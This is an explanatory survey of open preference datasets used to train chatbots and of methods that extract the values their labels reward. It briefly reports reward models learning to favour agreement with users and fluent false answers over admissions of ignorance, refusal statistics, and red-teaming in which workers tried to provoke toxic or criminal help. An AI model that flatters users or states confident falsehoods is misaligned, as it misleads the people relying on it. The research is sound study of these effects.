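# The implicit values of open preference datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer compared

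## What a preference dataset records and how it can carry values

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses from language models, and a label showing which response was preferred. Developers use these datasets late in a chatbot's training to move it toward the kinds of answers people tend to choose. The best-known ones that anyone can download are HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic; PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University; the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots; UltraFeedback, which OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored; and the HelpSteer series, from the chip maker NVIDIA.

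A model trained on one of these datasets learns whatever the choices reward, which can include things nobody meant to teach. The dataset's implicit value profile is the set of features that its choices reward or penalize, along with the size of each effect. Its implicit constitution is that profile written as a short list of principles in ordinary language.

### One pair and what it could teach

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and supplies a short draft with an apology, a promised date and a word of thanks. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. The preferred response, here the polite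 one, is called "chosen", and the curt one is called "rejected". Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair. The labeler is the person or model that makes the choice, and can be a paid worker, a visitor to a website or another language model.

Zeng and colleagues read the pair as a lesson in politeness and professionalism. A model could learn that from it, but it could just as well learn that longer answers win, that answers with text ready to copy win, or that one should apologize to people in authority. The pair alone can't distinguish these lessons. A large dataset can distinguish some of them, because other pairs will contain long answers that lost and blunt answers that won. But if two features nearly always occur together, even a hundred thousand pairs won't distinguish their effects.

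The label also gives no reason for the choice and often doesn't show how strong the preference was. The workers who labeled HH-RLHF could mark how strongly they preferred a response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A pair with one dangerous answer therefore counts as much in training as a pair with one slightly clumsy answer.

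### How training uses the pairs

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The developer collects prompts with good example responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. SFT doesn't include bad responses to compare with the good ones.

Preference pairs come in after that, often by way of a reward model. This is a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

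$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the dataset come out as probable as it can make them. (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the same formula for a different job, which is to rank whole models by their wins.)

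Preference optimization is the step that changes the chatbot itself. In the older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, since a model that chases the score without limit can end up far from any text the reward model has learned to judge. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set it out, DPO puts the chatbot's own probabilities in the place of the scores:

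$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability the chatbot now gives response y, π_ref(y) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Putting this r into the Bradley–Terry formula and training on the pairs raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

Neither route has access to the labeler's reasons. Ye and colleagues illustrate the danger with a training set in which the chosen responses mostly agree with the user. The reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, so it misranks new pairs in which the better response disagrees.

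Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest responses. They then tested the resulting reward model on a pair of responses, written by people, to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other is a fluent account with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the fluent one much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that the model was trained only on text written by models, so a human-written falsehood may have been unlike its training data. Still, on all of the few test items where it was confidently wrong, it scored a fluent but false answer above an admission of ignorance.

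### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as three draws, one after another. With p for the prompt, A and B for the responses and y for the label, the probability of any entry is

$$\Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(A, B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid A, B, p)$$

Somebody writes a prompt, one or more models answer it, and a labeler picks the answer they prefer. Labelers control only the last step, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to attribute everything in the dataset to them. If visitors to a website seldom ask about religion, or if the models all answer those questions the same way, the labelers' choices will reveal little about what they think about religion.

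Movva and colleagues accordingly distinguish two meanings of "the preferences in a dataset". One is a measurable preference, which concerns a feature on which the two responses differ. If both responses to every prompt rest on secular values, the file will look the same whether the labelers are devout or atheist, because they never had to choose between a secular answer and a traditional one.

The Bradley–Terry formula leads to the same result. Suppose for simplicity that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, with one weight for secular values. The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so any feature they share cancels out. If secular values cancel out in every pair, the labels can't change their weight. A real reward model is a neural network, which is more complex than a weighted sum, and it will still score a religious answer. That score will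 depend partly on pre-training and chance resemblances to the training responses, but not on any labeler's judgment of religion.

An expressed preference is a measurable preference that predicts which response is chosen. Movva and colleagues report its size as a win-rate effect, which is the change in a response's predicted chance of being chosen when it shows the feature, with length held constant. In the Chatbot Arena votes, refusing the user's request lowers that chance by 31 percentage points. A preference can also be measurable but barely expressed. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to contain responses with diverse values, about 12% of the pairs contrast an answer that depends on the person's circumstances with a definite recommendation, but this difference changes the predicted chance of being chosen by only one percentage point.

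These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause anyone's choice. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points. The labelers' politics probably don't explain this, since three quarters of them place themselves at the center or on the left. The pairs suggested instead that these responses lost because they brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. The labels still penalize the topic. It is therefore accurate to say that a dataset "rewards" or "penalizes" a feature, but risky to say that its labelers wanted that result.

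### Values, norms of conduct and style

Researchers in this field use the word "values" broadly. Zeng and colleagues apply it to politeness in an email. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write in *UltraFeedback* that preference data at sufficient scale reflects the "intrinsic values of the annotators". Audits of the datasets find at least three different kinds of thing called "values".

A value in the narrow sense is a position on a contested question, such as how much weight to give to tradition or authority. A norm of conduct concerns how an assistant should behave whatever the topic, such as when to refuse, when to admit doubt and whether to give an opinion when asked. Style is form, such as length, headings and bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues find all three in preference datasets. On style, they find that Markdown formatting raises a response's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by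 19 points. On conduct, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers the chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the effect of promoting "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" varied with the labeler's country, which looks like a value in the narrow sense.

Style, conduct and political positions overlap. A neutral tone on a partisan topic is partly style and partly conduct, and some people would also call it a political position. Even so, of the twenty features that Movva and colleagues pick out as interesting in their main table, perhaps one, about sustainability, comes close to a stand on a contested question. Most of the others concern directness, refusal, tone or layout. A finding that a dataset "encodes values" may therefore rest largely on evidence about refusals and layout.

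### The main datasets side by side

The datasets' sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. Bai and colleagues count comparisons, about 162,000 across all their batches. Chiang and colleagues list the same dataset at 338,704 conversations, presumably because each comparison contributes two. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) also count pairs in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Cui and colleagues started from 63,967 prompts with four responses each, which makes up to six pairs per prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes NVIDIA's first dataset, in which labelers rated each response separately, so pairs have to be built from the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the rating scales and, by the count in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), has 10,679 prompts with two responses each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) switched to direct comparison in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

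Chatbot Arena collects votes continuously, and its operators publish portions of them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contained 33,000 conversations, and LMArena (2025), as the site was later called, released 140,000 more from April to July 2025.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Prompts | Responses | Labeler | Question asked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Written by the workers in open conversation | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | US crowdworkers on MTurk; others hired on Upwork | Which is more helpful and honest? In a separate task: which is more harmful? | Bai and colleagues |
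| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 166,800 pairs on 44,600 prompts | Mostly written by language models, by category of harm | Small models of the Alpaca family | More than 28 people, working jointly with AI | Which is more helpful, and which is more harmless? Also one combined judgment | Ji and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023, 2025 | 33,000 and 140,000 conversations | Written by visitors | Two anonymous models | The same visitors, unpaid | Which is better? (or a tie, or both bad) | LMSYS; LMArena |
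| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 340,025 pairs on 63,967 prompts | Six public datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | About 37,100 rated responses | Spread over set types of task | Language models | Contractors hired through Scale AI | Scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | *HelpSteer* |
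| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,679 prompts, two responses each | Mainly ShareGPT, conversations that ChatGPT users shared | Language models | Human annotators | The same five scores | *HelpSteer2*; *Steerable Pluralism* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Real user prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat | Two per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | Three to five annotators per item, with specialists for science, code and languages | Which is better, and by how much? | Wang and colleagues |

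Three more datasets matter for the comparison. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the responses are Reddit comments written by people, and the labels come from upvotes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the task as predicting which of two answers readers are more likely to upvote. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, and the two datasets differ mainly in how the candidate responses were produced.

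Some of these datasets record which response is better, and others record how good each response is. This difference affects how long the labels stay valid. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Among the votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People grew harder to please but kept preferring the same model, so comparisons stay valid longer than judgments of whether a response is good enough. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer describe each score level in writing to keep scores consistent. In HelpSteer2, for example, a 4 for helpfulness means a response "completely aligned with the spirit" of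 the request.

### Who uses them in 2026

Researchers are the most visible users of these datasets. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on several of them for their 2026 audit. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering a model's behavior without retraining it, takes its questions from HelpSteer and compares its results with those of a 2025 method that learns from the HelpSteer ratings. HH-RLHF is also still distributed through AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, where its page, *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, was updated in August 2026 and shows three downloads.

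Age counts against the older sets. Wang and colleagues grade HH-RLHF as poor in both quality and diversity, because its responses came from a few models that were weak by 2025 standards and its crowdworkers had little supervision. (They give their own dataset full marks in every column, so some discount is in order.)

The largest laboratories keep most of their preference data private. In 2023 LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 models, none of which was available to outsiders. Two years later Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a rare public exception, but it dates from 2022. An audit of the open datasets therefore provides direct evidence about models trained on them, but much weaker evidence about the leading commercial chatbots, whose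 makers may have used different annotators and asked them different questions.

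## Methods for extracting principles from preference labels

An audit of a preference dataset needs a list of features to look for and a way to check whether the labels favor them. Four published methods draw their features from different sources: the literature on ethics, candidates generated by a language model, a small neural network, and a list researchers compiled by hand. The methods also use the labels differently, and one hardly uses them at all.

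### Value Imprint

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew their list of values from the ethics literature. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", assigned each collected paper a value based on its main theme, and grouped these values under seven headings. Five annotators then used the headings to label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. On a trial set of 200 texts that all five labeled, agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

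They used these labels to train a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, to assign one of the seven values to any text. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses texts that express a value or assigns that value to texts that don't.

| Value | What the user wrote in one text with this label | Share of the 6,501 texts | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
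| Information Seeking | Asks for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | Asks which branch of the military is largest | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | Plans to rob a dentist | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility/Tolerance | Compares Latinos to rats | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | Wants help with anxiety around people | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | Wants to lose ten pounds fast | 5.94% | 0.649 |
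| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | Asks how to buy a slave | 3.12% | 0.883 |

Obi and colleagues ran the classifier over every chosen and rejected text in HH-RLHF. They concluded that the dataset leans heavily toward information and has little to do with justice, well-being or civility. They said this would be concerning if developers used models trained on it in medicine or law enforcement.

However, the value shares are almost the same in the chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom/Knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones. For Information Seeking the shares are 31.71% and 31.82%, and for Justice both are 1.76%. The largest of these gaps, 0.13 points, is about 220 of the 169,352 texts on each side. Equal shares could hide pairs that lean in opposite directions, but those differences cancel out, so the labels show no overall preference for the value.

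The format of the data explains much of this. HH-RLHF stores the whole conversation in both columns, and the two versions usually differ only in the assistant's last reply. The classifier's input was also limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in longer conversations it probably left out the reply that the worker was judging. The examples in the table also suggest that the heading depends mostly on what the user asked. For example, the text about buying slaves is counted under Justice, although the assistant only asks whether the user is sure.

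Value Imprint therefore describes what the conversations are about much more than which answers annotators preferred. For another dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, Obi and colleagues classified only the first of the two answers, so the 78.17% share for Wisdom/Knowledge can't reflect a choice between them. The percentages are still useful for judging what a dataset could measure. For instance, under 2% of the conversations in HH-RLHF touch on rights.

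### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned the problem around: given the judgments, find the list. They look for the constitution c that lets a language model M reproduce as many of the original choices as possible,

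$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

where p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices the model makes when it follows c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. The limit matters, because a long enough list could simply describe every pair.

Nobody can search through all possible lists of sentences, so the algorithm takes a shortcut in five steps.

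1. Show a language model one pair and its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Convert each principle into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and group the near-duplicates into clusters.
3. Pick one principle at random from each cluster.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to every pair and answer with the first response, the second, or "not relevant". Count how often the answer matches the label and how often it contradicts it.
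5. Drop the principles that don't help, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by matches minus contradictions, and keep the top n.

The last two steps, testing and filtering, matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell on every dataset they tried. A language model can always suggest a reason for a choice, and the only way to tell whether that reason applies more generally is to count how often it predicts the choice in other pairs.

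Findeis and colleagues first ran the algorithm on 30 invented pairs with known rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry), and the constitutions it produced often came close to those rules. Results on real data are harder to interpret. A language model asked to pick the better response already agrees with most human choices, so high agreement doesn't show that the constitution captured anything. They therefore reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers to instructions, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With one extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one.

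The method can recover a preference that a model wouldn't have guessed. But reconstruction accuracy is weak evidence about the principles when a dataset's labelers want roughly what the model was already trained to provide. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that a model shown only one pair in the first step often writes a principle specific to that pair. One such principle was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a principle but can't improve it, and it may be drawn at random to represent a cluster of better ones. Henneking and Beger changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, and represented each cluster by the principle nearest its center. In a more elaborate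 version, they first grouped similar pairs, using separate embeddings for content, style and sentiment, and then showed the model three pairs from a group at once.

The elaborate version raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 71.2% to 76.2%, though only on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Adding the scores to the simpler version's prompt gave 76.8%, which suggests that labeling responses only "chosen" or "rejected" leaves out information the extraction could use. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, accuracy stayed between 60.5% and 60.8% with or without these changes.

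As a control, Henneking and Beger gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, and the judge still matched 56.6% of the HH-RLHF labels. The extracted principles raised agreement by only about four points, or some 20 pairs in a test set of 500.

### What's In My Human Feedback

What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), a method by Movva and colleagues, analyzes the responses first and uses the preference labels only at the end. It doesn't ask a language model to guess the reasons for the preferences. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret the result directly.

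To make the record readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct it from a few features. For each dataset, the network learns 32 features and uses about four of them for any one pair. A feature's value, z, is positive if response A shows more of it, negative if B does, and zero if the feature doesn't separate them. The choice of 32 is a judgment call. With 128, Community Alignment yielded 72 distinct features instead of 24, but more of the features overlapped.

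The features have no names, so a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes in a phrase what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs, producing five candidate descriptions. Another model, given only a description, marks which response in each of 300 new pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's value, z, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. The mean correlation is only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what the feature measures, and they advise reading example pairs before relying on it.

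Up to this point the procedure has produced a list of measurable preferences. To find the expressed ones, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature j:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here y = 1 means that the labeler chose A, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, ℓ is the difference in word count between A and B, and α is a constant. Both z and ℓ are measured in standard deviations. The coefficient β_j gives the size of the preference, because a one-unit rise in the feature multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^(β_j). In Community Alignment, giving concrete, practical suggestions has a coefficient of 0.39, so a one-unit rise multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

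The term γℓ controls for length. Labelers in many datasets tend to choose longer responses, and a response with examples or caveats is usually longer than one without. If the regression left length out, such a feature could get a large coefficient just because it makes responses longer. However, a WIMHF profile with length held constant can't show whether labelers prefer length itself.

For the win-rate effect, Movva and colleagues fit the regression again with a simpler variable in place of z. It equals 1 if A shows more of the feature and 0 if B does, and they leave out the pairs that don't differ. The effect is the average, over the pairs, of

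$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)$$

A feature's effect is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has the feature, minus its chance when B has it. Because the researchers shuffle the order of the responses, the effect of −31 points for refusals on Chatbot Arena means that a refusing response wins roughly 34.5% of the time against a response of similar length that doesn't refuse, which wins the other 65.5%. It doesn't mean that refusing lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 19%.

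Some outside evidence supports WIMHF's features. Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes labelers' explanations of their choices, which WIMHF does not use. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active in that response pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team checked 47 features and found all of them clear and 41 helpful.

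WIMHF is poorly suited to measuring how much labelers value correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as math and coding, because a text embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Accuracy could therefore be what labelers care about most and still be missing from the profile. This may be one reason the features capture, on average, only about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over chance.

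*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a newer method. It has a language model write reasons for choosing either option, condenses those reasons into named dimensions, and finds matching directions in the embeddings. The method has worked better on movies, wines and moral dilemmas than on chatbot responses, where its dimensions account for only about 6% of the variation.

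### Feedback Forensics

Results are hard to compare across datasets when a network learns new features for each one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025), which shares several authors with Inverse Constitutional AI, tests the same 40 traits on every dataset. The traits come from earlier research and online discussions of chatbot behavior, and include formatting ("uses more emojis"), tone ("is more polite") and conduct ("refuses to answer the question"). For each pair of responses and each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the response that shows the trait more, or answers "both" or "neither", without regard to the preference labels.

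Two quantities come out of the comparison between marks and labels. Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the annotating model picks one response over the other. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labels agree with those picks beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of relevant pairs in which the labeler chose the response with the trait, and p_e is the share that chance alone would produce. The final score is

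$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

p_e is usually estimated from how often each side picks the response in a given position. Findeis and colleagues instead fix it at 0.5, because the annotating model sees the two responses in random order. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts labeled the same pairs, 77% of the labels favor the response listed second in the file, so the usual estimate would count much of the agreement as chance and shrink the strength for conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

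With p_e at 0.5, kappa is 2p_o − 1, the share of wins minus the share of losses. This is the same quantity as WIMHF's win-rate effect, apart from the adjustment for length. Ignoring ties, strength is the number of pairs that the response with the trait won, minus the number it lost, divided by all the pairs in the dataset. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks its principles by the same difference between wins and losses.

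### A rare feature and a common one

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. It has 1,000 pairs of responses, all equally long. In 20 pairs, only one response advises the user to see a doctor, and labelers choose that response 18 times. In 600 pairs, only one response has a bulleted list, and labelers choose it 360 times.

| | Advises seeing a doctor | Uses a bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
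| Pairs that the feature separates | 20 | 600 |
| Wins and losses | 18 and 2 | 360 and 240 |
| Win-rate effect | 90% − 10% = +80 points | 60% − 40% = +20 points |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Strength | 0.016 | 0.12 |

The medical advice is four times as important as the list when measured by win-rate effect, but the list is more than seven times as important as the advice when measured by strength. Win-rate effect is more useful for predicting how a model trained on these labels will answer medical questions, while strength is better for summarizing what most of the labels reward.

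The large effect is also less certain. With only 20 pairs, 18 wins would be compatible with a true win rate of about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a win-rate effect of +40 to +94 points. Inverse Constitutional AI would drop the medical principle because it applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found only 70 in which one response was more offensive than the other. Kappa for that trait was 0.74, the highest of all 40 traits, but its strength was 0.005, so a safety team that looked only at strength would miss it.

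Relevance also depends on judging whether a trait applies to a pair, which people find hard. Two of the researchers marked 101 pairs by hand for ten traits. When they and Gemini both thought a trait applied, they agreed 88% of the time on which response showed it, though only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The two researchers' agreement with each other on whether a trait applied at all was low, with an average kappa of 0.34 and a kappa of 0.09 for politeness. Any error in that judgment directly affects strength.

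The choice of annotating model also affects the results. In a test that compared chatbots rather than datasets, Findeis and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference in strength between two families of models changed by about 0.1 on a typical trait and by 0.54 on the trait that changed most. Strengths in that test reached 0.84, far higher than in preference datasets, so the errors in preference datasets may be smaller too. Still, a gap of a few hundredths between two datasets is weak evidence of a real difference until a different annotating model reproduces it.

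### The methods on the same data

| Method | Where the features come from | What the labels are for | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Imprint | Seven values from the ethics literature | Only to sort texts into chosen and rejected | Share of texts under each value |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | A language model's explanations of single choices | Proposing principles and testing them | A short ranked list of principles |
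| WIMHF | A network trained on differences between responses | The final regression | Named features with win-rate effects |
| Feedback Forensics | 40 traits that researchers compiled | The comparison with the trait marks | A strength for each trait |

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Reddit. They took the top ten features from each method on each dataset, entered each set of ten into a regression that controlled for length, and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. For WIMHF, 43 of 50 did, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Redundant features would do badly on this test, because each feature has to predict something that the other nine don't.

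A single regression then included all twenty features for each dataset. Across datasets, 34 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant, as were 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's, so each method had found features the other missed. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method had eight significant features there on its own, but in the joint regression all eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant and only four of WIMHF's did.

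On Chatbot Arena, none of the ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI captured the voters' preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown formatting, two of the largest effects that WIMHF found there. It produced broad statements instead, such as one about addressing the request with creativity and clarity. Perhaps a language model asked to explain a single choice tends to give a respectable reason. A developer may learn very little from such a broad principle, even if it is significant.

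The comparison is somewhat less convincing because WIMHF's developers designed it. The omission also depends on how many principles one examines. When Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidates on pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM and picked out the suspicious ones by hand, they found a principle favoring numbered lists, which matched 62.3% of the Arena labels to which it applied. Inverse Constitutional AI can also work with very little data. The same team wrote constitutions for two individual Arena users from nine and twelve votes, which left none for testing.

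Freely generated principles are a poor basis for comparing groups of labelers. For the *Feedback Forensics* paper, Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI twice on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, once with labels from experts and once with labels from non-experts. Out of 400 candidates, the method kept three principles for the experts and five for the non-experts, and no two had the same wording. One list included a preference for "more detailed explanations" and the other a preference for "a more detailed analysis". It's hard to know whether the labelers differed or only the phrasing did. Fixed traits allow a direct comparison, in which verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for the experts and 0.35 for the non-experts.

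However, a fixed list of traits misses any that its compilers didn't think of. The same exercise turned up "level of detail", which isn't among the 40 traits. It therefore works best to find features with WIMHF or Inverse Constitutional AI first, then use a common set of measures for them in every dataset. Movva and colleagues do something similar when they compare datasets.

### From a list of principles to a decision

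Suppose an audit produces three principles: prefer concise responses, prefer responses with examples, and prefer polite responses. In a new pair, response A is more concise, while B is more polite and gives an example. The list alone doesn't determine which response is preferred, because B wins by majority vote but A wins if conciseness takes priority.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how often the chosen response depends on the way a constitution is applied. They used Inverse Constitutional AI with six different language models to extract principles from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and built constitutions of up to 30 principles. They then applied each constitution in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the second, a model gave a verdict under each principle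 separately, and the majority decided. The two procedures chose the same response in 73.4% of pairs. In the rest, the choice depended on how the principles were applied, which the constitution didn't specify.

The language model given the whole list matched 64.5% of the original labels, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues argue that part of the language model's lead comes from its own preferences rather than the constitution, since it can fall back on those preferences when principles are vague or in conflict. The same problem arose with AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o agreed with people even without a constitution.

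They also tried a decision tree, which applies one principle at a time until it reaches a verdict. It did worst, at 58.0%. A tree is easy to read when a few principles take priority over the rest, but it is an inefficient way to represent a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, for odd d. With 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 endpoints, too many for anyone to inspect.

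Better principles narrow the gap between the language model and the majority vote. In a revision called ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues test candidate principles early on a small sample, discard the weak ones, and have a model rewrite the middling ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and their accuracy was nearly equal, at 65.5% for the language model and 64.6% for the majority vote. The majority vote, which anyone can check by hand, therefore loses little accuracy when the principles are clear enough.

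Rewriting the principles did much less to make different models apply them the same way. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair and both considered it relevant, they favored the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with ICAI+. A single model that repeated the task favored the same response 80.5% of the time, so noise accounts for much of the disagreement, but the models also interpret the principles differently.

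Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should always report a constitution together with the models and procedure that produced and applied it. Even the best combination in their tests disagreed with about a third of the labels. An implicit constitution is better read as a summary of tendencies than as a set of rules that settles cases, and each tendency may hold only when nothing else in the pair favors the other response. A regression on all of a dataset's WIMHF features at once comes closer to a rule, because its coefficients fix how much each feature counts against the others. But a person can't read and apply a table of weights as they could a constitution, which is what made constitutions attractive.

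## HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF: paid workers judging help and harm

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF both cover helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict because a helpful assistant does what the user asks and a harmless one sometimes has to decline. Anthropic's workers judged the two in separate conversations, so each pair of responses in HH-RLHF has a label for one or the other. Peking University's workers judged both on the same pair.

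### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues invited US workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and found that about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations and kept those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They also hired workers on Upwork, a freelancing site, after a similarly light check. About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks, while a larger pool on MTurk mostly tried to provoke bad behavior. Bai and colleagues did not test workers' judgment because they assumed that good writers would also be good at choosing between responses.

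Of the 28 select workers who answered an anonymous survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and 19 were white. The published results don't cover politics or religion, so we can't tell from them whether the group leaned one way on contested questions.

In both tasks, workers chatted with an assistant that offered two responses at every turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there, usually for about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice, editing or anything else an assistant could do in text, and picked the more helpful and honest response. The other task was red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Workers tried to make the assistant use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Training then treats the other response as the better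 one.

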